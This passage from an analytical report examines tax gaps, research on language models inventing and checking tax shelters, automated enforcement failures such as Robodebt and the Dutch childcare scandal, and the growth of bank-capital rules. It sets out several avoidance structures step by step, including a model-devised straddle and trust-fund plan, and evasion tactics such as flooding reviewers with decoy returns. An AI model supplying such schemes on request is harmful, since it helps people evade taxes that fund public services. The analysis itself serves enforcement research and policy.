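The tax gap estimate for 2022–23 has risen by 1.8 percentage points in two years, more than the whole fall since 2005–06. TaxWatch, a group that monitors British tax enforcement, points out in *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) that HMRC almost always revises its figures upwards. The long-run improvement could therefore shrink or disappear.

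The American series looks steadier. The IRS projected that people had paid 85.1% of their taxes on time for 2017 to 2019, and estimated about 85% for 2022. It concluded that the tax gap had grown with the economy and that taxpayers' behaviour hadn't changed. But its 2022 figure, like its misreporting rates, relies largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, so it could hardly reflect later changes in behaviour. These figures can't show whether AI has helped either side.

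Avoidance is also a tiny part of the official UK gap. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) breaks down the gap for 2023–24 by cause:

| Cause | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Failure to take reasonable care | 31% |
| Error | 15% |
| Evasion | 14% |
| Legal interpretation | 12% |
| Non-payment | 12% |
| Criminal attacks | 9% |
| Hidden economy | 5% |
| Avoidance | 1% |

Avoidance cost £0.7 billion, far less than carelessness and error together. About £0.2 billion of that came from schemes that promoters marketed. HMRC calls the breakdown illustrative because it relies partly on assumptions and expert judgement.

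The "legal interpretation" category covers cases where HMRC and the taxpayer disagree about what the law means and no avoidance scheme is involved. If AI makes plausible legal arguments easier to produce, some of its effect could show up in this category instead of under avoidance.

The estimates also miss much of the most successful avoidance. In the American measure, a scheme that works leaves no tax due, so it adds nothing to the gap. HMRC's definition is wider and includes arrangements that follow the letter of the law but defeat its intent. But HMRC judges them by the law in force at the time, so if Parliament closes a loophole, the earlier estimates don't rise. A low figure for avoidance could mean that people rarely try it or that the law often allows it.

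Research on AI and tax sometimes overlooks these distinctions. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* says that tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year. That is roughly the entire US tax gap, meaning the tax still unpaid after late payments and enforcement. The gap includes honest mistakes, undeclared cash income and tax that people reported but couldn't pay.

### Simulating the planner and the auditor

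Official figures show little about avoidance, so researchers have simulated it. In 2016 Erik Hemberg and colleagues ran an evolutionary contest between tax schemes and audit policies. Each scheme was a series of transactions, and each audit policy gave points to signs of a possible scheme. The program favoured schemes that saved tax without attracting an audit, and audit policies that caught those schemes. It then made small changes to the best of each and repeated the contest.

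They tested this on a known scheme called iBOB, short for "Installment Bogus Optional Basis". Suppose a family's partnership owns a hotel that cost $1 million and is now worth $3 million. The family sells nearly all of its share in the partnership to a second partnership it controls, for a promise of payment years later. The family owes tax on this sale only as the payments arrive. But the law lets the first partnership treat the hotel as if it had cost about $3 million, so it can sell the hotel to an outsider for that price and report almost no gain.

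Neither side gained a lasting advantage, because schemes adapted to the audit policies, the policies caught up, and the cycle began again. The spam filter's performance in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment followed a similar cycle. The method was hard to extend because someone had to translate each section of tax law into code.

In an MIT master's thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) gave the two roles to language models. The planner proposed transactions that would reduce both tax and suspicion, and the auditor wrote patterns to detect them. The planner consistently found iBOB, then found variants that worked better than the known ones. The auditor's patterns became more precise in response, and the advantage again moved back and forth.

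The planner's new variants suggest that detecting a known scheme isn't enough, though the simulation covered only one type of scheme. It also kept the law fixed, which ruled out the enforcer's strongest move, changing the law. A legislature could stop the version in the example by delaying the hotel's new tax cost until the family had paid tax on the first sale, and the planner would then have to find a different gap.

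### Can a language model invent a tax shelter?

Shelter Check, the proposed search of tax law for gaps, needs a model that can invent strategies and recognise which ones work. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* tested both abilities on 36 known American strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's list of abusive transactions. Experts spent at least nine hours per strategy writing out the relevant law, the starting facts, the goal and the steps. The set excludes schemes that depend on uncertain valuations, as the easement deals did.

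The researchers gave two models from 2024 the law, the facts and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 attempts by OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A plan could pass even if it differed from the known strategy. But the researchers had already done a large part of a planner's work by picking out the relevant provisions from hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law.

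One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which several parties pool investments, and a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one side gains what the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 60% of the fund and each side of the straddle has moved by $1 million. The plan has three steps:

1. The fund closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer receives 60% of the loss, or $600,000.
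2. The other parties put in more money, reducing the taxpayer's share to 20%.
3. The fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year, and the taxpayer receives only $200,000 of the gain.

The taxpayer now has a net loss of $400,000 for tax purposes, although the two bets cancelled out. Congress had restricted straddles to stop people from claiming the loss in one year and putting off the gain. This plan avoids the restriction by closing both bets in the same year, and relies on the fund's rules to give most of the gain to someone else.

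The expert gave the plan full marks based on the provisions in the prompt. But *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) concludes that the plan would probably lose in court and that users would likely have to report it. The verdicts are compatible because a court can apply broader doctrines that weren't in the prompt. In the experiment, the model combined provisions in a new way but didn't produce a safe way to avoid tax.

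Models were worse at rejecting bad strategies. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could no longer work, then asked three reasoning models from 2025 whether the result was viable, meaning that someone could reasonably argue for it. The correct answer was always no, but OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20.

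None of the three models called a broken strategy legally correct, but this is weak evidence about their judgement because the researchers had revised the broken steps until no model did. When the models graded the strategies that o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had invented, their grades agreed poorly with the expert's. All these models have long been superseded, and current models may do much better at both tasks.

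The researchers shared all 36 strategies with the IRS but published only five, partly to avoid helping people minimise their tax. In Fox Business' *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on*, Blair-Stanek worried that large law and accounting firms might already be building similar tools privately.

### Finding a loophole in the pattern of results

*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a system that looks for loopholes without asking a language model to judge each plan. They encoded selected laws from several countries as computer rules. A simulated American company that owned a patent could set up subsidiaries abroad and license or transfer the patent between them. In every plan the researchers compared, the company did business in the same four countries and earned the same revenue from customers.

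When the researchers ranked the plans by after-tax profit, the profit dropped in steps. If the law treated the plans alike, they would all leave roughly the same profit, so the steps suggested that some groups of plans had a special advantage. Plans in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch provisions about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups.

A second program found the structure that the profitable plans shared. An Irish company, managed from Bermuda, licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest of the group. Companies used this structure, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" that Schneier described, from roughly 2000 to 2020.

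A government could use this method to see which provisions the best avoidance plans depend on, which would tell legislators where to start. However, the researchers knew which scheme they were looking for and had included the laws that made it possible. They also found that even the larger language models they tried couldn't translate legal rules into code reliably enough. In 2025, checking a whole tax code this way would still have required many hours of expert work.

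### What HMRC's £10 billion means

HMRC credits AI and advanced analytics with protecting or recovering £10 billion in 2025–26. That is a fifth of its compliance yield, the £50.2 billion that it estimates the government would have lost without its work.

HMRC defines the £10 billion as the tax from interventions that these tools "directly enabled". The figure seems to count all the money from each case, although officers might have found some of them by older methods. It also combines AI with other data analysis, so it doesn't show how much extra tax AI brought in.

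The figure also doesn't show that HMRC is winning against avoidance. HMRC's examples include software that flags suspicious returns, scans documents in complex cases and summarises information for officers, but none of them searches the law for gaps. HMRC estimates that court decisions in its favour protected £8.2 billion in the same year, partly by discouraging others from using similar arrangements. Those decisions may have done more to curb avoidance than AI did.

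Yield can also be high while the tax gap grows. HMRC collected and protected a record £48 billion in 2024–25, yet by its latest estimates the tax gap rose from 6.0% to 6.4%. As in the inspection game, inspectors find more per check when more people underpay.

### Whom the search helps more

The planner needs only one good gap, an advantage that grows when experts have to check a model's ideas. In the Shelter Check test, o3 accepted 35 of the 36 real strategies and 12 of the 36 broken ones. Suppose one model drafts 1,000 strategies, 50 of which work, and a second model as accurate as o3 screens them. It would approve about 49 that work and 317 that don't. If an expert needs nine hours to check each one, a government that wants to find every gap would have to check all 366, which would take about 3,300 hours. A planner who wants just one can expect to find it after seven or eight checks, in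 less than 70 hours.

Better models would produce fewer false leads for both tax planners and the government, and would save the government more hours than the planners. But the government also has to pass a new law to close the gap, and until it does, the planner's clients can keep using the gap.

Finding the Son of BOSS scheme was a small part of the delay. Suppose promoters had been selling it for 18 months when the IRS issued its notice. The IRS then took another four and a half years to collect most of the settlement money. Halving the first period with AI would have shortened the whole process by only about an eighth. AI might also have sped up the later stages, for example by reading promoters' files, but it couldn't have shortened the time that courts and Congress took to settle the dispute over the six-year limit.

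A government gains much more by searching bills, as Schneier hopes legislators will, because nobody has used the gaps yet and an amendment may be enough to close one. Two of the 36 strategies in Shelter Check exploited flaws in the wording of the 2017 US tax law, the kind of mistake such a search might catch. The government also has the advantage against marketed schemes, because one client or informant can lead it to the promoter and then to the other clients.

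AI that searches existing law for gaps probably helps tax planners more than tax authorities at present, especially planners who design a separate scheme for each wealthy client. Planners can use a gap as soon as they find it, and they may need only a reasonable argument for the scheme if nobody audits the return. A tax authority has to win the argument in court or persuade legislators to change the law. Broad anti-avoidance standards reduce the planners' advantage because they let the authority challenge a new scheme without waiting for a new law.

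## False alarms, human review and the right to appeal

An official has to examine each case that a tax authority pursues, and some of the people involved have done nothing wrong. Banks also stop honest payments, and exchanges flag honest market makers, but a customer whose card is declined can try another bank. Nobody can switch to another tax authority or benefits office, where a false alarm can end in a demand for money. Public enforcers therefore can't choose a detector only by how many breaches it catches.

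### How many flags are right

Suppose people file a million tax returns and 1% of them, or 10,000, contain a breach. A detector finds 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other returns:

true flags = 10,000 × 90% = 9,000

false alarms = 990,000 × 5% = 49,500

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags (about 15%) are right, because honest returns are so common. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the detector wrongly flags 4,950 returns, and about 65% of its flags are right.

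Now suppose the authority has enough staff to review 10,000 cases a year. The staff choose flagged cases at random and always judge them correctly. The table adds a third, more cautious detector, which finds only 70% of breaches but wrongly flags 0.1% of honest returns.

| | Finds 90%, 5% false alarms | Finds 90%, 0.5% false alarms | Finds 70%, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 58,500 | 13,950 | 7,990 |
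| Flags reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,990 |
| Breaches confirmed | 1,538 | 6,452 | 7,000 |
| Honest people investigated | 8,462 | 3,548 | 990 |

The cautious detector misses 3,000 breaches, but the authority confirms more breaches with it than with either of the other two detectors and has time left over. A real office would review the most suspicious returns first instead of choosing at random, which has much the same effect as using a more cautious detector.

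Evaders benefit when the review queue is full. With the first detector, an evader has a 15% chance of being caught, so the penalty must be about 5.5 times the gain to make evasion unprofitable on average. With the second, the chance is 65%, and a penalty of just over half the gain is enough.

When the review queue is full, additional evaders also lower each one's chance of getting caught. If the number of breaches doubles to 20,000, the second detector raises 22,900 flags and that chance falls from 65% to 39%. Evaders could get a similar result by using AI to file decoys. If the detector flagged 20,000 lawful but odd-looking returns, the chance would fall from 65% to 27%. Jin and colleagues warned against investing in detection alone because of this kind of congestion.

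An enforcer can get around the limit by skipping the review and making flagged people prove that they owe nothing. Australia tried this.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia used a scheme known as Robodebt to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but it shows what can happen when an agency automates detection and drops human review.

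The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings people declared with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that this comparison produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated roughly 20,000. Under the new automated system, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in one year.

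Robodebt saved time by no longer having officers search for evidence. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues describe the earlier process in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if those didn't settle the matter, generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the person had to find the records, some of them six years old. If they didn't, the system divided the earnings in the tax data evenly across the fortnights of the period.

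Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no wages. The tax office has a record of A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore counts A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates a debt of A$6,500, although the person owes nothing.

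This fault lay in the model. Averaging works for people with steady wages, but people who claim benefits for part of a year often don't have them.

The second fault was that the department had no legal right to demand money on the basis of an average, because Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that in 2015 one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers, and that in 2017 another intentionally misled the ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints against the government. The commission referred neither official for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

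The third fault was the burden of proof. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that recipients had to disprove a debt with old payslips and bank statements, while the department had the power to demand the same records. Nobody had told recipients to keep their payslips. Some had moved and never received the first letter, and the system could take their silence to mean they had no answer.

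The system's mistakes also went undetected when people didn't reply. Glenn, then acting ombudsman, reported that about 20% of people contacted turned out to have no debt, much as under the manual process, and objected to calling this an error rate. But the figure left out false debts among people who never replied. Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. The arithmetic was correct, but that didn't mean people owed the money.

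The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the department wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, which works out to about A$2,000 each. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, on top of refunds and about A$112 million paid in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reported that some victims had gone without food or taken their own lives.

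### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded tens of thousands of euros from a family. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Unlike Robodebt, this case involved machine learning. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the authority used a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which used a few dozen indicators. One indicator was whether the applicant had a second nationality, which had no bearing on whether a family was entitled to the benefit.

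The authority also kept a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, and the Dutch data protection regulator said it often labelled people wrongly (Associated Press, 2022). According to a press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, being on the blacklist raised a person's risk score in the childcare system. An unconfirmed suspicion could therefore make the system more likely to flag that person.

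Enforcement can also concentrate on certain groups because of where the model's data comes from. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2023) show in *Predictive Enforcement* that an enforcer that watches only where the current risk seems high enough to justify it will watch places with a record of crime too much, even when its predictions are unbiased. An agency can correct this by also checking some people the model rates as low-risk.

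The tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit if they couldn't account for part of their costs, which made each mistake far more expensive. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document €500 of childcare costs could owe all of it. Parents also had to prove they had paid, often without knowing which document was missing.

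A more accurate model would have spared many families an investigation, but a family correctly flagged for one missing receipt would still have faced ruin. In Australia, by contrast, using actual fortnightly wages would have prevented most of the false debts.

The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 for the blacklist. The blacklist had no basis in statute and often contained incorrect data, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. The fines are small compared with the compensation, which starts at €30,000 for each recognised victim.

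### Should enforcers publish their tests?

The best argument for secrecy is that evaders can use whatever honest people learn about a test. In the models of Che and colleagues, an enforcer's data lose their value once evaders can see them. Staff and contractors can also sell what they know. Karanicolas notes the concern that someone who knows which patterns an insider-trading detector flags might sell that knowledge or trade on it.

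The best argument for publication is that people can't contest a decision they don't understand, and outsiders often notice errors that officials miss. Karanicolas cites an Arkansas algorithm that cut home care for disabled patients. The patients could see the results were wrong, while officials and the system's designers insisted it was working as intended. In Australia, the first Robodebt letters didn't clearly explain the averaging, so many people didn't know what they had to disprove. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

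Disclosing how a test works helps evaders more when they can change what it measures. Publishing the averaging method would barely have helped them, because a benefit claimant can't alter the wages an employer has already reported. But publishing the exact size at which a payment looks suspicious lets a money launderer keep each payment below it.

Engineers can make disclosure safer by changing a model regularly or adding randomness to it, but Karanicolas points out that this also makes the model harder to interpret, so the public learns less from seeing it. He found that agencies' obligations in 2024 centred on listing their uses of AI and assessing the risks. This lets people know that a system exists but doesn't necessarily let them influence or challenge it. Contractors may also withhold details as trade secrets. He recommends that agencies withhold information only if releasing it would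 clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm outweighs the public interest.

Recent law has moved towards explaining decisions without publishing the whole model. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used their personal data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

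The court suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is useful to a loan applicant, but it could also show a fraudster how to avoid detection. EU law lets governments restrict the right to this information to protect tax collection and criminal investigations, so the ruling doesn't oblige a tax authority to reveal how its fraud detector works.

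In August 2025 a British tribunal ordered HMRC, the tax authority, to confirm or deny that it used AI in dealing with claims for research tax relief. HMRC had refused, arguing that an answer could harm tax collection, though knowing that a detector exists helps an evader very little. The tribunal gave this order partly because HMRC's silence was itself damaging taxpayers' trust.

In the US, an April 2025 White House memo replaced the one Karanicolas described but kept a requirement that people affected by high-impact government AI have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. In Australia, a rule due to start on 10 December 2026 will require government agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate using personal information.

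These rules allow an agency to keep its method of choosing cases secret while disclosing the evidence in each case. For example, before having to pay, a taxpayer needs to know that a bank reported £3,000 of interest and the return showed none, but doesn't need to know the score that led to the audit. If the score is the only evidence, this compromise fails, and the agency arguably has no case to bring.

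### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI can save reviewers time by summarising files and finding missing documents. If AI doubled the number of reviews in the tax example to 20,000, the authority could check every flag from the second detector and confirm all 9,000 breaches. With the first detector, it would still confirm only about 3,100. Faster review therefore helps much more when the false-alarm rate is low.

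Human review risks becoming a formality. Karanicolas warns that people tend to defer to automated recommendations, and that checking a decision properly may take as long as making it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that its system was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payments to doctors. But a requirement for human approval can mean little when reviews are this short. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, but a signature doesn't prove that the signer reviewed the case.

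Automation may also increase refusals. A US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. Other changes may have contributed, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of automation.

### AI-written appeals

Few people appeal, even when they have a good chance of winning. In 2023, private insurers in the US Medicare programme refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research group KFF. Patients and doctors appealed about 11.7% of the refusals and won 81.7% of those appeals at least partly, so appeals overturned fewer than one refusal in ten, even counting partial wins.

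Free AI tools can now draft an appeal from a refusal letter and the policy documents. If they led people to appeal half of the refusals, insurers would have to handle 1.6 million appeals instead of about 370,000. Many patients would get treatment they were entitled to. Insurers would also have less reason to refuse doubtful requests hoping nobody would appeal.

In tax enforcement, evaders can use the same tools to delay payment. Suppose an appeal takes as much staff time as a first review and comes out of the same budget of 10,000 reviews. With the second detector, the authority confirms about 6,100 breaches a year if 10% of the people found in breach appeal. If all of them appeal, it confirms about 3,900, even though every appeal fails. If AI then halves the time needed for each review and appeal, the authority confirms about 7,800, which more than makes up for the extra appeals, provided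 that the faster reviews are as accurate as the slow ones.

An agency could limit the number of appeals by charging a fee or restricting the grounds, but that would also stop people like the Robodebt victims from appealing. Avoiding wrong decisions reduces appeals without shutting those people out. Successful appeals can help with this, because they reveal false alarms that the enforcer would otherwise record as breaches. Karanicolas suggests that a successful appeal, or a certain number of them, could trigger a new assessment of the whole system.

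Appeals alone can't show how often a system is wrong. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so KFF's figure doesn't mean that 82% of all refusals were mistaken. To find the true rate, an insurer or agency could have independent reviewers re-decide a random sample of cases, including those nobody appealed, without seeing the AI's recommendation. Comparing their decisions with the original ones, from both before and after AI took over part of the review, would show whether AI had made the process more accurate.

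## Does the contest make rules more complex?

Rights to an explanation, a human review and an appeal protect people from false alarms, but they add to the rules that agencies and firms have to follow. Closing the gaps that evaders find adds more, and if this continues, the rules could grow until hardly anyone understands them. Some economists think this has already happened in banking. Some lawyers think a broad standard can stop the growth, and others think much of the detail is worth the burden.

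### What makes a law complex

A law can be complex because its text is long, because many of its provisions affect one another, or because it takes a lot of work to obey. These three measures can diverge:

| Change | Length of text | Interactions | Work to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more tax bracket | one more line | hardly any | hardly any |
| A new one-sentence definition of "income" | almost the same | many | may rise a lot |
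| Ten more pages on deep-sea mining | longer | few | none for most people |
| Free software that fills in tax returns | the same | the same | falls |

In both public debate and research, people have often judged legal complexity by what is easy to count. Cauble (2019) criticises politicians who cite superficial signs of complexity, such as by promising to cut the number of tax brackets. *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*, a study of the US Code (the collected federal statutes), found that earlier empirical work had used only simple measures of size, such as the number of pages in a bill. It proposes measuring how hard the law is to learn.

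Patches add possible interactions faster than they add text. A law with *n* provisions has

*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

possible pairs, so 10 provisions have 45 pairs and 20 have 190. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other. But if one pair in 50 combines in a way that nobody intended, the shorter law has about one such flaw and the longer one about four. The tax strategy that OpenAI's o1-preview devised used a flaw of this kind, by combining the rules for trust funds with those for offsetting bets.

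### The regulatory dialectic

The economist Edward Kane called the cycle of rules and avoidance the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel's idea that change comes from conflict between opposing forces. A regulator imposes a rule, banks avoid it or lobby against it, and the regulator responds with a new rule that banks try to avoid. In inspection games the two sides usually reach a balance, but Kane (2012) wrote in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* that his game "has no stationary equilibrium".

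Kane also describes avoidance and lobbying as quick, and new regulation as usually slow. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, had already suggested that this difference in speed grows when technology changes fast, because bank managers on average adapt better than the agencies that supervise them. He offered this as a hypothesis to explain American banking in the 1960s and 1970s, but it would apply equally well to AI.

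Avoidance doesn't always lead to a new rule. The US government insures bank deposits up to a limit, now $250,000 per depositor at each bank. A private network called CDARS split large deposits among its member banks so that one customer could insure as much as $50 million. More than 3,000 institutions had joined by 2012. Kane concluded that an avoidance method can become so common that the authorities hesitate to stop it.

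The dialectic explains why rules keep changing but not why they grow, since a new rule could be shorter than the one it replaces. For rules to keep growing, legislators must also leave the old ones in place. According to Tax Notes, Congress rarely deletes sections of the US tax code, even when new sections have effectively replaced them.

### The growth of bank-capital rules

Banking is the best-documented example. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, who lose their money before depositors and other lenders do. In 1988 regulators from the main financial centres agreed on minimum capital rules, known as Basel I. The rules sorted assets into five groups with risk weights from 0% to 100%, and required capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €100 loan needed €8 of capital whether the company was sound or close to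 failing.

A bank could exploit this by selling its safest loans and keeping the risky ones, which pay more interest but needed no more capital. Basel II, agreed in 2004, tried to fix the problem by letting large banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models. Basel III followed after the financial crisis. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by a Bank of England official, compared the three:

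| Agreement | Pages | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I (1988) | 30 | five fixed risk weights |
| Basel II (2004) | 347 | banks may use their own models for loans |
| Basel III (2010) | 616 | higher requirements, plus rules on liquidity and total borrowing |

The last figure adds several documents together. In *Basel Becomes Babel as Conflicting Rules Undermine Safety*, Onaran put Basel III at 509 pages with 78 calculus equations, so the page count depends on which documents one counts. Length also understates the change, because while the text grew about twentyfold, the number of calculations a large bank had to make rose from single figures to several million. Most of the new complexity was in the banks' models, which outsiders couldn't see.

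Gaming was only one cause of this growth. Banks exploited Basel I, but critics also called it inaccurate and unfair because it treated very different risks alike. Regulators also wanted Basel II to encourage banks to manage risk better. Some of Basel III covers new subjects, such as whether a bank has enough cash to survive a run. These motives overlap, so nobody can say exactly how many of the 616 pages each one explains.

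Haldane and Madouros think the complexity invites more gaming, because detailed risk weights make it nearly impossible for outsiders to compare banks. They tested whether the detail helped predict which banks would fail. Of about 100 large banks worldwide, 37 failed or needed government help during the crisis. Before the crisis, these banks' risk-weighted capital ratios weren't significantly different from the survivors'. But their leverage ratios, which compare capital with total assets and ignore risk, were 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

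The result reversed among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio didn't. One explanation Haldane and Madouros give is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them into riskier assets. That explanation weakens the case for simple rules. Most other countries had no such minimum before the crisis, so the leverage ratio may have predicted failure well among large banks partly because few of them had a reason to game it.

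### How banks used their own models

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened in Germany when banks began to use their own models in 2007. Under the new approach, a bank estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so large banks had some loans under the new approach and others still waiting for approval. The banks estimated the chance of default for both, but the estimate affected the required capital only under the new approach.

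This let Behn and colleagues compare banks that lent to the same company in the same year, one under the new approach and the other still awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the same thing, but only the first needed less capital if its estimate was low. Estimates under the new approach were 22% to 29% lower. That reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%, so a loan that would otherwise need €8 of capital would need about €6.60 to €7.

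The loans weren't safer. Losses on them were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates the banks charged, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. The underestimates were also larger at banks that had more to gain, such as those short of capital. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for all loans under the new approach by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

It is hard to say whether this was evasion or avoidance. Supervisors had approved the models, and banks' estimates for existing borrowers didn't change significantly when those borrowers moved to the new approach. But the models underestimated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks used the discretion the models gave them, though they acknowledge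 other explanations. They also didn't weigh the missing capital against possible benefits, such as more lending.

The study supports Haldane and Madouros's claim that detailed rules leave room for gaming. The problem was worse under a version that let banks estimate more quantities themselves. But banks had also gamed the simple rule, Basel I, which gave them a reason to choose riskier loans. Basel II instead gave them a reason to understate the risk.

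The detailed rules also favoured large banks, because small ones couldn't afford the models. Banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't.

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much banks can gain from their models. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. This adds a simple rule to a complex one, so banks that use models now have to do both calculations.

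### Can a broad standard stop the growth?

Haldane and Madouros recommended that experienced supervisors use their judgement with a smaller rulebook, according to *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), the Bank of England's press release on their speech. This would replace some rules with standards.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule settles it before people act, for example by listing the substances that a factory may not release into a river. A standard, such as a ban on "hazardous" releases, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was hazardous. The difference is one of degree. If everyone knows the court will rely on a recent government study, the standard works almost like a list.

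David Weisbach argued for standards in tax law in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Suppose a rule taxes 99 of 100 kinds of deal correctly. In many fields the hundredth kind wouldn't matter, because it is rare. But taxpayers will rearrange their affairs to use it if it saves them money, so it doesn't stay rare, and drafters have to add a provision for it. With a broad standard against abuse, they can leave the hundredth kind to the courts. Levmore published a reply, *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, in which he notes that Weisbach stressed a possible link between standards and simplicity. He also notes Weisbach's point that the government can use anti-abuse rules against a taxpayer, but a taxpayer can't use them to escape an unfair result.

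Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends on how many people face the question. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and each firm spends $100 looking it up. A standard costs only $100,000 to write, but each firm spends $2,000 on legal advice. The rule costs $900,000 more at the start and saves each firm $1,900, so it is cheaper overall if more than about 474 firms need an answer. This favours rules for ordinary business and standards for unusual schemes, which is close to what Weisbach proposed.

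The main objection is that standards leave people uncertain. Choi writes in *The substantive canons of tax law* that American courts have traditionally applied anti-abuse doctrines by weighing the facts of each case without considering the tax statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which makes the results inconsistent. Congress wrote one of these doctrines into law in 2010 but didn't clearly say when it applies. Choi suggests treating the doctrines as presumptions that a statute's text or purpose can rebut. This would reduce taxpayers' uncertainty, though they could still dispute what Congress intended.

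A standard can therefore shorten the statute and still increase the work of complying with it. The law may not stay short for long, because court decisions and official guidance accumulate around the standard.

Legislators may also be unwilling to give officials so much discretion. Kane compares regulators with parents, who can simply punish a child for using a loophole. Governments find this harder because citizens can appeal to courts and vote for someone else.

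### When detail is worth having

Economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argues that rules should have the right amount of detail, which is not necessarily the least. Suppose one pollutant does $100 of harm per barrel and another does $20, and a simple rule charges factories $60 a barrel for either. A factory that gains $80 by releasing a barrel of the worse pollutant will release it, although the harm exceeds the gain by $20. A factory that would gain $40 by releasing a barrel of the milder one won't, although the gain would exceed the harm by $20. Separate charges of $100 and $20 would correct both decisions, for a total benefit of $40. The extra detail is worthwhile if it costs less than $40 per such pair of factories to write, learn and apply.

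Complex rules are often less burdensome than their length suggests, because people can ignore the ones that don't concern them. In one of Kaplow's examples, a complex set of rules governs which roads trucks may use to carry hazardous goods. Most drivers never read it, while the few who regularly carry such goods learn it thoroughly. High spending on compliance may simply mean that the rules affect many important decisions. If nobody spends anything on compliance, the detail may be useless.

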